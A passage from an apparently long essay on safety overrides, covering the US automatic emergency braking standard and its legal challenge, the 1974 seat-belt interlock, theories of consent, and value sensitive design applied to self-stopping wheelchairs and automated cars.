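Two more tests check for false interventions. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches in the road. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if the system adds more than a quarter of a g of braking. The agency regards these tests as a minimum. They cover two known causes of false braking, but they don't measure how often a car would brake for a shadow in a year of ordinary driving. NHTSA also considered requiring carmakers to document how they prevent false braking, or to store data whenever the system activates, but it adopted neither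 requirement. Stored data would have helped drivers like Joanna Peyrache, who need to prove that the car braked for no reason.

NHTSA's standard forbids any control whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off. Carmakers asked for one, but NHTSA refused, saying the standard already met their concerns. The standard lets the system switch itself off in certain situations, such as when a driver selects a towing mode in which automatic braking would be unsafe. UN Regulation No. 152 allows an off switch if the system comes back on the next time the car starts.

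A switch removes more protection than the accelerator override did in the Paris crash, because it disables automatic braking before any danger has appeared. It also lets a driver give up protection that belongs partly to other people, such as pedestrians, who have no say in the decision.

### Lives and dollars

NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. The agency estimates the cost at $354 million a year, according to a Reuters report that Boursorama published in translation as *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The net benefit over the life of the vehicles is between $5.82 billion and $7.26 billion.

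These calculations require a dollar value for preventing a death. The Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million in 2020 prices, below the $14.1 million in NHTSA's later work on drunk driving. The department's figure is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death.

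The exact dollar value placed on a life matters little here. If the estimates are right, the standard would cost just under $1 million per life saved, even without counting the injuries it would prevent, so anyone who values a life at more than that should think it worth the money.

The cost estimate is easier to challenge. Americans buy about 15.5 million new light vehicles a year, so the estimated $354 million a year comes to about $23 per vehicle, enough for better software but not for many new sensors. Carmakers complained that NHTSA had not fully considered their costs. On the agency's lower estimate, the benefits would justify spending up to about $400 per vehicle. If most cars needed $500 of extra equipment, the standard would cost more than those benefits are worth.

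### What carmakers still decide

The standard sets no trigger threshold and leaves the timing and force of the braking to the manufacturer, provided that the car does not touch the target. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define "imminent", but the agency declined, saying that the word has its plain meaning.

The tests nevertheless limit how late a car can brake. On a dry road, hard braking slows a car by about 9 metres per second squared, so a car travelling at 50 mph must start braking about 1.2 seconds before it would hit a stationary target. A driver can wait longer if she swerves, because moving two metres sideways takes about 0.9 seconds of hard steering at any speed. So at 50 mph the car must start braking about a third of a second before the last moment when an alert driver could still steer round the obstacle.

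At 25 mph the conflict disappears, because the car can still stop in time if it brakes 0.6 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to steer. On these figures, the last moment to brake and the last moment to steer are the same at about 36 mph (58 km/h). The 2020 text of the UN regulation fits this pattern, since it allows a car travelling at 60 km/h to hit a stationary car, but not one travelling at 40 km/h.

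When an American car brakes automatically at high speed, some drivers would have swerved safely, and they will experience the braking as a false intervention. The requirement to avoid all contact therefore lowers the threshold for braking, although the standard does not specify one. This may still be the right policy, since many drivers who could steer away do not, and some who do will hit something else. But it is a judgement about which error is worse, and it is written into the standard as a distance between a bumper and a target.

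### The carmakers' challenge

In June 2024 the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation petitioned the agency to reconsider, as did Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus. They wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 6 mph, and to pass a car that succeeded on, for example, five runs out of seven. The second request matters because a car that avoids the target 95% of the time has only a 70% chance of succeeding seven times in a row, but a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least five times. To be confident of passing every run, a manufacturer has to build in a margin, and an easy way to do that is to make the car brake earlier.

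NHTSA rejected both requests in November 2024. The carmakers had pointed out that only one vehicle in the agency's tests of 2023 models avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and it still failed some runs of the hardest test. The agency replied that nobody had designed that vehicle to meet the standard, and that it cost less than the average new car. It added that the law allows a standard to force the development of new technology, so the standard can be lawful even if no existing car passes every test. Consumer Reports welcomed the decision in *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact*. John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called it disastrous and predicted that the standard would endlessly frustrate drivers.

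*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes the legal challenge to the standard and the government's response. The Alliance sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. In February the Department of Transportation asked the court to put the case on hold while it reviewed the standard. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed within four days. By that spring, according to the law firm Sidley, NHTSA's agenda included changes to the deadline and the tests. On 23 March 2026 the department told the court it was preparing a proposal to amend the standard and give carmakers two more years to comply.

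The proposal, which appeared on 24 November, would move the deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031, or a year later for small manufacturers. The extension is not yet final, although NHTSA headlined its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline remains in force until the agency issues a final rule. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own faults.

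The agency says the technology has progressed less than it expected, and that in preliminary tests 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Its earlier optimism rested partly on a daytime test at 43 mph, so the new results do not contradict it. But the announcement gives no pass rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether carmakers need two years, one, or none. In the formal notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*, the agency also raises a more practical problem, since carmakers must certify that their vehicles comply and cannot sell those that do not.

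Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance that includes consumer organisations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). It notes that about 90% of new cars already have some form of emergency braking, and finds it odd that the department is hurrying driverless cars onto the road while giving ordinary ones more time. Neither point is decisive, because a car can have emergency braking and still fail these tests, and driverless cars usually carry far more expensive sensors.

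The group's argument about the harm from delay is stronger. If the estimate of 362 lives a year is right, and carmakers would improve nothing without the requirement, cars sold during the two extra years would be involved in roughly 700 deaths that the standard would have prevented. The true number is probably lower, since many cars will improve anyway.

In a lawsuit still pending in late November, the Alliance argues that the standard is practically impossible to meet with available technology. A court can judge that claim because the law requires safety standards to be practicable. It can also ask whether the agency explained its decision. How much a driver's irritation should count against a pedestrian's life is much harder to litigate, and no party has asked the court to decide it.

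### What ratings add

Carmakers also respond to ratings, which buyers and insurers can use long before a regulation takes effect. The government's New Car Assessment Program has included automatic braking since model year 2018, and NHTSA reports that about 65% of new vehicles met the program's test for braking behind another vehicle. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that they would make low-speed emergency braking standard, and by 2022 about 90% of new light vehicles had it. But the promise covers speeds only up to 25 mph, and most deaths and injuries happen at higher speeds.

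The insurers' institute later tested cars by driving them at 43 mph toward a stationary vehicle. The share that avoided it on every run rose from 10% among 2023 models to 56% among 2024 models. No law required this improvement, which was large for a single year, though part of it may reflect which models the institute tested.

Ratings are less likely to protect pedestrians, because pedestrian braking, unlike braking behind a lorry, mostly protects people other than the buyer. NHTSA gave this as a reason for not relying on the market. Ratings can also be delayed, as the standard has been. Shepardson (2025) reported that the agency had postponed adding pedestrian braking to its ratings until the 2027 model year, after carmakers complained that it had not published some of the test procedures. A car that earns top marks for stopping behind a target may also still brake unnecessarily when it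 encounters a shadow.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

Public anger has ended an American safety override once. For the 1974 model year, NHTSA's rules led carmakers to fit an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the driver and any front passenger had buckled up. A seat sensor detected weight, and occupants had to sit down before fastening their belts, so they couldn't leave the belts permanently buckled behind them. A bag of shopping or a dog on the passenger seat could keep the car from starting.

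The interlock was a compromise. The agency had wanted airbags or some other protection that worked without the occupant's help, but carmakers resisted, and Ford's leaders took their case to President Nixon. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst tell the story in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990). Drivers had no part in the bargain and encountered the interlock only when they went to buy a car.

The interlock got more people to wear belts. Leon Robertson, a researcher at the insurers' institute, watched drivers on the road and found that 59% of those in cars with the interlock wore a belt, compared with 28% in the previous year's models, which had only a buzzer and a light. About two in five drivers with the interlock had still found a way round it or had unbuckled after starting the car.

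Congress abolished the interlock requirement in October 1974, little more than a year after the cars it applied to went on sale. It barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock or accepting one as a way to comply with a safety standard, and limited any required belt buzzer to eight seconds. Members who voted for repeal pleased constituents who dealt with the interlock every morning, while the people it would have saved could not write in to object because they did not know it would save them.

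Later events suggest that Americans will accept compulsion, though opponents of overrides sometimes treat the episode as proof that they won't. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a plan to require automatic belts or airbags. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held in *State Farm* that the agency had not given adequate reasons for abandoning it. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole then brought the requirement back, but offered to withdraw it if enough states made wearing a belt compulsory. New York passed the first such law in 1984, and most states followed. Belt use rose from about 14% in the early 1980s to about 91% today.

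People came to accept police enforcement of seat belt use after rejecting cars that enforced it automatically. A driver can still disobey a law, and a law does not leave her stranded in a car park because there is a bag of groceries on the seat. But attitudes to belts also changed over those years, so the method of enforcement is only part of why people accepted one and not the other.

In 2012 Congress relaxed the ban and removed the eight-second limit. NHTSA still cannot require a seat-belt interlock, but it can allow carmakers to use one. General Motors now sells cars with a gentler version, which keeps the car in Park for up to 20 seconds if the driver has not buckled up and then lets them shift. The 1974 protest got rid of a bad design quickly, but it also kept the agency from trying better ones for 38 years.

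The *State Farm* decision also matters to the dispute over emergency braking because it lets an agency change its mind about a standard only if it explains why. Safety groups can sue if the explanation is poor.

### Expertise and consent

In 1974 Congress overruled the engineers, who were right about seat belts. Some readers will conclude that experts should make such choices. NHTSA's staff know how long a car takes to stop, and without that knowledge the public could easily demand a standard that no car can meet.

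The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, but denies that this gives them authority. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he imagines a reply to an expert who claims the right to rule: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The reply is especially strong here because much of the disagreement about emergency braking is not about engineering. An expert can estimate that a lower threshold would prevent ten more deaths and cause 50,000 more false stops, but she cannot determine from her training whether that is a good exchange. Experts are still needed to identify the choices, since few members of the public would notice that "five runs out of seven" affects how early a car brakes.

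Individual consent is a different basis. John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Since few people agree expressly, he held that using a country counts as tacit consent, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway", which would mean that anyone who uses the road has accepted its rules.

David Hume thought this absurd. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he compared it to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, even though he can leave only by jumping into the sea. A pedestrian is in much the same position. She cannot get to work or school without crossing a road, so crossing one does not show that she accepts how cars will respond to her. A driver has somewhat more choice because she can pick one model over another, but once every new car must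 have the same override, she can avoid it only by buying an old one.

Requiring everyone's express consent would not help either. One person could block any rule, and the existing risks, to which nobody consented, would continue.

### A setting for each driver

Consent might still work if each user could choose how her own driverless car behaves. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed a dial that lets the passenger set how much her own life counts against other people's. At one end the car always favours others, at the other it always favours her, and in the middle it treats everyone alike.

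Suppose the car can stay on course, with a 50% chance of killing a pedestrian, or swerve, with a 30% chance of killing its passenger. Let w be the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − w the weight on the pedestrian's. Swerving is the better choice when 0.5(1 − w) is greater than 0.3w, or w is below 0.625. With the dial in the middle, at 0.5, the car swerves. If the passenger sets it to 0.7, the car stays on course.

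Contissa and colleagues make a legal argument for the dial. Many legal systems excuse a person who harms a stranger to save her own life in an emergency, but an engineer who makes the same choice years earlier, for customers he has never met, can hardly claim that excuse. The dial would return the decision, and the responsibility for it, to the person whose life is at stake.

But the law excuses people in emergencies partly because they are terrified and have no time to think, whereas someone who sets a dial in her driveway has plenty of time. And the pedestrian, like the child in Millar's tunnel, has not consented to the setting.

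Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller make a different objection in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017), arguing that personal settings would leave even car users worse off. The table illustrates the argument with invented figures for the yearly risk of dying on the road, per million people. Its last row adds someone who never uses a car.

| | Everyone else's car minimises total deaths | Everyone else's car protects its occupant |
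|---|---|---|
| A user whose car minimises total deaths | 40 | 90 |
| A user whose car protects her | 20 | 60 |
| Someone who never uses a car | 50 | 100 |

Each user is safer if her own car protects her, whatever other people choose. Her risk is 20 instead of 40 if the others choose the considerate setting, and 60 instead of 90 if they don't. If everyone reasons this way, they all face a risk of 60, although they could have had 40, and no one can improve matters by switching alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose a single setting that minimises total harm, and that self-interested users have reason to welcome it.

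The argument requires users to be in roughly the same position, and they are not. A car set to minimize deaths will seldom sacrifice a family of five, but it will more often sacrifice a man who drives alone. Suppose his risk is 70 under the compulsory setting and 60 when everyone looks after themselves. He could reasonably object that the rule serves other people's interests and not his. The state would then have to make the moral argument that fairness requires the rule, instead of appealing to his own advantage.

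Such people might also refuse to buy the cars. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found that Americans approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of people, but preferred to ride in cars that would not. They were also much less willing to buy a driverless car if the government required it to make that sacrifice. If driverless cars are safer overall, a strict rule could lead to more deaths by keeping people in their old cars. The answers came from online surveys about cars that nobody could yet buy, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

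An off switch for emergency braking raises the same problem in an ordinary car. A driver who turns off pedestrian braking avoids some false stops but puts people on foot at greater risk, while hoping that drivers near her own children leave theirs on. The last row of the table matters most here. Someone who never drives can't bargain with drivers for protection, because she has nothing to give up in return. Her claim to protection rests on the harm that others may do to her, and a public authority has to enforce that claim.

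### Fair procedure and who uses it

Norman Daniels and James Sabin considered a similar disagreement in *Limits to Health Care* (1997), an article about insurers that refuse to pay for some treatments. People who cannot agree on the right limits, they argued, may still accept a decision if the procedure behind it is fair. They set four conditions:

1. The decision and the reasons for it are public.
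2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant.
3. People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker can revise it.
4. Somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold.

FMVSS 127 meets these conditions fairly well. NHTSA published hundreds of pages of reasons, answered objections to its draft, reconsidered some details and now faces a court that can send the standard back. A threshold that a carmaker writes into its software meets them poorly, because the company need not publish or justify it and nobody outside can appeal against it, although a recall or a lawsuit may force a change after people have been hurt. The American system therefore applies its most careful procedure to how cars must perform on the test track, while carmakers decide much of what their cars do on the road.

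Some people use the public procedure far more than others, a weakness that the four conditions do not cover. NHTSA received over 1,000 comments on its 2023 draft, from a wide range of people and organisations. After it issued the standard, any interested person had 45 days to petition for changes. Every petition came from a company or a trade association, including a late one from Autotalks, which wanted the standard to cover radio communication between vehicles. The imbalance is not by itself a sign of unfairness, because safety groups had got most of what they wanted and had less reason to petition.

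Research on other agencies is less reassuring. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 federal rules in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006). Businesses sent more than half of the comments and public interest groups about 6%, and the agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted. Most of those rules attracted little attention, so the finding may not apply to one as prominent as emergency braking. Interest groups can also influence a rule before there is a draft to comment on. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters found in *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011) that industry had, on average, well over a hundred times as many contacts with the Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did while the agency was drafting rules on toxic air pollution.

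Pedestrians are especially hard to organise because, unlike carmakers, they hardly ever think of themselves as a group. Cars killed 6,272 of them in 2019, more than three times the 1,798 people who died in rear-end crashes. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and the National Consumers League both speak partly for pedestrians, and the League objected to an earlier NHTSA delay of the standard. Insurers are useful allies because they pay for injuries, though they also pay when a car brakes unnecessarily and is hit from behind.

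The tests show that the drafters had pedestrians in mind, because the mannequins represent only an adult and a child on foot. A car can therefore pass without recognising a cyclist or a person in a wheelchair. Wheelchair users would probably have noticed the omission at once if the agency had asked them to help design the tests.

For the November 2026 proposal, NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Surprisingly, the agency still needs these data two and a half years after it issued the standard. The request favours manufacturers. Owners and pedestrians can describe individual incidents, such as a car stopping for a bridge or a near miss, but only manufacturers have records from enough vehicles to calculate a rate. Unless NHTSA obtains and publishes those records, nobody else will be able to check the manufacturers' evidence.

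### Citizens' panels

Some governments have paid members of the public, chosen by lot or to resemble the population, to study a question together. Britain has used such a panel to consider value judgements in technical rules. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the health service in England should provide. In 2002 it set up a Citizens Council of 30 people and asked it, among other things, how much a patient's age should count in these decisions. NICE incorporated several of the council's conclusions into *Social Value Judgements*, its guide for the committees that assess treatments.

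NICE did not accept all of its Citizens Council's recommendations. In 2006 most council members supported a "rule of rescue", under which the health service would sometimes spend more than usual to save an identifiable person in immediate danger of death. NICE declined to adopt it because the money would come from the care of other, unidentified patients. That decision was defensible, and NICE explained it publicly, but it shows that the council could only advise.

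France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate, a panel of 150 people drawn by lot, dealt more directly with cars. In 2020, after months of hearings, it recommended cutting the motorway speed limit from 130 km/h to 110. Many of its members drove, so they were proposing a limit on themselves. President Macron said he would take up all but three of the convention's 149 proposals, and the speed limit was one of the three he set aside. Drivers outside the panel had more influence over that result than the drivers who sat on it. The yellow vest protests had begun less than two years earlier over the price of fuel, and anger at a lower speed limit on country roads had contributed to them.

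NHTSA could ask a panel the narrower question of how many drivers may be stopped needlessly to save one pedestrian. The panel could see the test results, hear from a carmaker and a bereaved family, and experience a false stop on a track. Choosing members by lottery would also bring in people who seldom drive, such as those the insurers' institute excluded from its survey on speed limiters. The agency would not have to follow the panel's advice. But American courts require an agency to respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, so if the panel, or a charity that paid for one, submitted its findings before the comment period closed, NHTSA would have to explain any disagreement in writing.

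## How designers find out what affected people value

Engineers have usually settled most of a safety override's design by the time a regulator asks the public about it. Value sensitive design is a method for finding out earlier what matters to the people a technology affects and building the answers into technical choices. Batya Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington have developed it since the mid-1990s. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, though the method concentrates on values with moral weight, such as privacy and autonomy.

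### Three kinds of investigation

Designers who use the method combine three kinds of investigation and repeat them as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they list the groups the technology affects and what each may gain or lose, write working definitions of the values at stake, and identify likely conflicts. The list includes direct stakeholders, who use the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who never use it but are affected by it, as a pedestrian is when a car brakes or fails to. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often thought about hospitals and insurers but too little about patients.

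An empirical investigation uses interviews, observation or experiments to find out what affected people want, how they rank it, and whether they behave as they say. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. In their example, an elderly person dislikes a video system that lets relatives check on her. When asked why, she says she doesn't mind them knowing that she has a visitor, but she doesn't want them to know who it is. A designer could respond with a sensor that reports that she has a visitor without showing the visitor's face.

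In a technical investigation, designers examine how a mechanism supports or hinders a value, then create or change a design. When Friedman's group redesigned the Mozilla web browser so that people could give informed consent to cookies, early tests suggested that constant requests would numb users into agreeing to everything. The group then changed both the software and its definition of informed consent, adding "minimal distraction" to the criteria.

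### Whom a self-stopping wheelchair affects

Much depends on whom designers ask when they build powered wheelchairs that stop or steer away from obstacles. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) explains that many care homes ban powered chairs entirely, for fear that residents with cognitive impairments will hurt themselves or others. Other homes screen drivers. About 65% of older people in Canadian institutions have cognitive impairments, so the bans and tests affect many residents. Someone who is too weak to push a manual chair and isn't allowed to drive a powered one has to wait for staff to move them.

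A conceptual investigation of such a chair might start with this list:

| Who | Direct or indirect | What they may want |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Direct | To go where she likes without injury or embarrassment |
| Other residents | Indirect | Not to be hit, especially if they are frail |
| Care staff | Direct if they adjust the chair | Fewer accidents and less pushing, but no constant calls to free a stuck chair |
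| Family | Indirect | Her safety, and also her happiness |
| The care home | Indirect | Few injuries and a rule it can apply to everyone |
| The maker | Indirect | A chair that sells and does not lead to lawsuits |

Safety conflicts with independence when the chair stops short of a table the user wants to reach. Access to a chair can also conflict with other people's safety, so a frail neighbour may prefer the ban. Dignity is easier to overlook. When an obstacle has stopped How and colleagues' chair for about two seconds, a recorded voice suggests a way out, such as "try turning left", and repeats it every five seconds. If the user pulls up close to a friend to talk, the chair could treat the friend as an obstacle and keep telling the user to turn away.

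Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat most conflicts between values as constraints on the design and look for a solution that respects both. In this case, the wheelchair could speak only while the user is pushing the joystick, through a small speaker in the headrest. She would still get the help without being embarrassed, and nobody would be less safe.

Some affected people, such as residents with dementia, may struggle to speak for themselves. Friedman and colleagues want members of such groups to take part in the design, or advocates if that is impossible. But an advocate may have different priorities. A daughter may worry more about a fall than her mother does, and her mother is the one who will have to stay in her room if the home bans the chair.

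### Mixing the user's command with the machine's

Many experimental wheelchairs blend the joystick command with one calculated by the machine. Let h be the user's command, m the machine's, and w the weight on the user's, between 0 and 1. The motors receive

u = wh + (1 − w)m.

When w, the weight given to the user's command, is 1, the chair is an ordinary powered wheelchair, and when w is 0, the user is a passenger. If her command is 1 metre per second and the machine's is 0.2, a weight of 0.5 gives 0.6 metres per second. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) notes that wheelchair researchers have widely adopted this formula.

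Blending the user's command with the machine's has a serious flaw, because the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead of a wheelchair. The user steers 20 degrees left to pass it, and the machine steers 20 degrees right. With equal weights, the wheelchair drives into the pillar. Blending can also weaken a stop. If the machine commands zero speed and the user pushes forward, a weight of 0.5 only halves the speed she asked for.

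The weight may be fixed, as in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020), or it may change from moment to moment. Trautman lists some of the measures designers use to set it, including the machine's confidence in its path and the operator's reliability. A user with a tremor may seem unreliable because she moves the joystick erratically, even though she knows exactly where she wants to go. If the software treats her tremor as poor judgement, it wrongly takes control away from her.

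Trautman also shows what the weight assumes. Let s be the variance of the machine's planned movement, a measure of how uncertain the plan is, and let g measure how far the machine may depart from the user's command. Under certain simplifying assumptions,

w = s / (s + g).

The user gets more weight when the machine is less certain (a larger s) or has less freedom to depart from her command (a smaller g). If s is three times g, her weight is 0.75. Trautman addresses the pillar problem by considering several possible paths and choosing one that is safe, efficient and close to what the user wants, such as a path to the left of the pillar. This is better engineering, but someone still has to choose g and so decide how freely the machine can depart from the user's command.

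The wheelchair designed by How and colleagues has a camera at the front. When an obstacle is too close, the computer blocks movement towards it but lets the user steer in any other direction, rather than blending its steering commands with the user's. The designers chose this hard limit over fuller automation because they wanted to support the user's abilities without replacing her.

### What people did in the trials

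How and colleagues first drove the chair towards a wall, a walking frame, a cane, a standing person and a moving person, and then with nothing in the way. The system responded correctly each time. Two older adults with cognitive impairments then drove an obstacle course with and without the system. With it, they had fewer collisions and found driving less demanding, but they did not finish faster. Two people are enough to show that the system can help, but too few to show how often it would. Because the camera faces forward, the trial also provides little evidence about the danger to someone standing behind a reversing chair.

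An earlier chair from the same Toronto laboratory had a touch-sensitive skirt that stopped it on contact. A trial summarised by How and colleagues tested it with six nursing-home residents who had mild dementia. The researchers observed each resident in a manual chair, gave 12 hours of training in the powered one, and let those who proved suitable use it for longer. The chair stopped before any serious collision, although bumps in the floor and gaps in the skirt caused false and missed stops. One resident got around more and felt better. Another disliked the chair's slowness and bulky look, and the rest were not suited to longer use. The override gave one resident access to powered mobility that they might not otherwise have had, but it was not enough for most of the group.

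Other studies recruit people who are easier to test. *CoNav Chair* (2025) compared manual, autonomous and shared control with 21 healthy, non-disabled participants in a cramped indoor setting, and reported that shared control was the most usable. This is useful evidence about the steering, but people who don't need a wheelchair are poorly placed to judge what it is like to depend on one. *SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) instead recruited people with neurological disorders who already drove powered chairs, and counted their collisions with and without assistance on three increasingly difficult circuits. *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives* (Kairy, Rushton and colleagues, 2014) included caregivers as well as users.

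Even a good sample of people who already drive powered wheelchairs leaves out those whose care homes won't let them use one. An unwanted stop takes away control that a competent driver already has, and it is paternalistic if only she is at risk. A resident who is banned from driving may gladly accept the same stop if it means she can have a chair at all. A designer who interviews only one of these groups will misjudge how much a false intervention matters to the other.

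### How a finding changes a setting

One trial bears directly on the weight w. It tested CARMEN, a wheelchair that blends the user's steering with its own, with 18 mostly older adults who had physical or cognitive disabilities. They drove through a household course in two modes, one that only prevented collisions and one in which user and machine shared control throughout. According to How and colleagues' summary, everyone finished with shared control, but some people could not finish with collision prevention alone. Shared control was also generally more efficient, except for users with high cognitive ability, who may have resisted the machine's help.

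The formula gives how far a user must push the joystick to counter the machine's steering. Suppose w is 0.5 and a woman wants to turn 30 degrees left to join a friend, while the machine steers 10 degrees right towards the open corridor. To go 30 degrees left, she has to push the joystick 70 degrees left. If w is 0.8, she has to push it only 40 degrees. A designer who accepts the finding would therefore raise w for users like her.

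For someone with poor impulse control, a weight of 0.8 could be dangerous if blending were the only protection. The designer could add a separate hard stop like How and colleagues', so that w affected the route but the user could not drive into anyone. That would protect the neighbours while giving the woman more say over where she goes. A clinician could set w based on a memory test, or the user could try several settings and choose one. Letting her choose gives her more control and, with the hard stop in place, adds little risk for others.

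The stopping distance can be adjusted in a similar way. How and colleagues mention 700 millimetres as an example, which would keep a resident well away from a dining table. But a chair that brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second and less than 5 centimetres to stop from 0.3 metres per second. If the permitted distance shrank as the chair slowed, she could approach the table slowly without putting anyone across the corridor at greater risk.

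### The guardian angel study

Cars have far more users than smart wheelchairs, but studies of what drivers want from an override also have problems. For *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Maurer, Erbach and colleagues put 24 people in a driving simulator to find out whether they would accept a car that could overrule them. The team included researchers from the car-parts maker Bosch and a media university in Stuttgart.

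Each participant drove two simulated routes. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the participant pulled out, and the car braked and steered to avoid it. On the other, participants missed a sign while using their phones at the researchers' request, so the car braked hard and made the turn for them. When the car took over, half the participants heard beeps and the other half heard it explain what it was doing.

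After the near-collision, 23 of the 24 said they would like the system in their own car. Opinions on the missed turn were mixed, and some people braked or steered against the system. But in a general questionnaire at the end, only eight people preferred to hand over control in critical situations, while ten said it would depend and six wanted to drive without automation.

The two results need not contradict each other. A driver can welcome one brief rescue but dislike the idea of handing over "control" in general. The rescue had also just worked, and Maurer and colleagues never had the car brake for a danger that did not exist. Fourteen participants said they would stop using such technology if it behaved erratically, so one mistaken rescue in the simulator might have lowered the figure of 23 considerably.

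The sample was probably also biased in favour of the override. The participants came from Bosch and a nearby university, all but one said they had a high affinity for technology, and none was over 59. Maurer and colleagues also started from the view that a car which detects a threat and can avoid it is "ethically obliged to intervene". They could therefore learn from their questionnaires how to make the override acceptable, but were less likely to conclude from them that it should not exist.

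Two findings could still change a design. Nearly all participants wanted a warning before the car took over, though Maurer and colleagues doubt there would always be time for one. Earlier warnings would also mean more false alarms. The cameras showed that most participants kept pressing the accelerator while the car was saving them, although some who heard the spoken explanation let go. If drivers in real cars also keep pressing it, some could cancel a rescue by accident, as the Paris taxi driver cancelled his car's braking.

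### Asking experts about a cyclist

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts on automated vehicles instead of drivers. They invited 35 experts, and 18 agreed to take part, 12 from universities and six from industry. The experts worked through a questionnaire during an online interview while the researcher mostly listened. They first said what a self-driving car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and Suryana and colleagues sorted their answers into 13 kinds of reason, such as safety, obeying the law, fairness, comfort and efficiency.

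The experts then watched a video in which a self-driving car catches up with a cyclist riding at half its speed. The other lane is empty, but the car cannot legally cross the double yellow lines to enter it, and no safe passing zone is in sight. The passenger will be late for a meeting if the car slows down. Some experts predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist because engineers program cars to obey the law, but only one, a specialist in automated driving law, said it should. Several others thought it should overtake, because waiting could hold up traffic, frustrate the passenger and make the cyclist nervous. Some expected the passenger to take the wheel and overtake anyway.

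Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety comes first, that efficiency and comfort come second, and that obeying traffic law may give way when it conflicts with these aims. But some experts cited safety as a reason to wait and others as a reason to overtake, so putting safety first does not settle which the car should do. The designer still has to compare the risk of a head-on crash with the risk to a cyclist who has a car close behind.

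The interviews are good evidence of how specialists reason, but nobody was interviewed as a cyclist or an oncoming driver, the people most at risk. A cyclist might prefer a car that stays behind him to one that passes him illegally, and an oncoming driver almost certainly would. Suryana and colleagues suggest that future work could include regulators, insurers and urban planners. Cyclists would be an obvious addition, since the scenario involves passing one.

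### Which value should win

Even if designers ask the right people, value sensitive design does not tell them what to do with the answers. Brey (2009) classifies it as an approach within computer science, not ethics. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that it lacks an explicit ethical theory for deciding between values. She warned that without one, designers may treat what people happen to value as what they ought to value. For example, if most residents want to ban powered chairs, that does not show that a ban is fair to the few who need them.

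Friedman and her colleagues accept that knowing what people want does not settle what is right. They recommend that stakeholders discuss any conflicts that design cannot remove. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) adds a more definite procedure called "value dams and flows". Designers first discard any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to, then favour the remaining options that many people like.

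Suppose 80 people live or work in a care home and ten of them would drive the chair. If eight of those ten strongly object to a long stopping distance, their objections could be enough to rule it out, even though they are only 10% of the total and would lose a simple vote. The procedure fails if eight frail neighbours object just as strongly to every shorter distance, because no option survives and somebody still has to choose. It also works badly for residents who cannot express a strong objection.

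A defender could fairly reply that no ethical theory is generally accepted, so a method that adopted one would lose everyone who rejects it. But if the method has no ethical theory, a company that has to choose between the drivers and the neighbours should give its own moral reasons, and not present its choice as the result of the method.

### Who chooses the people and the list

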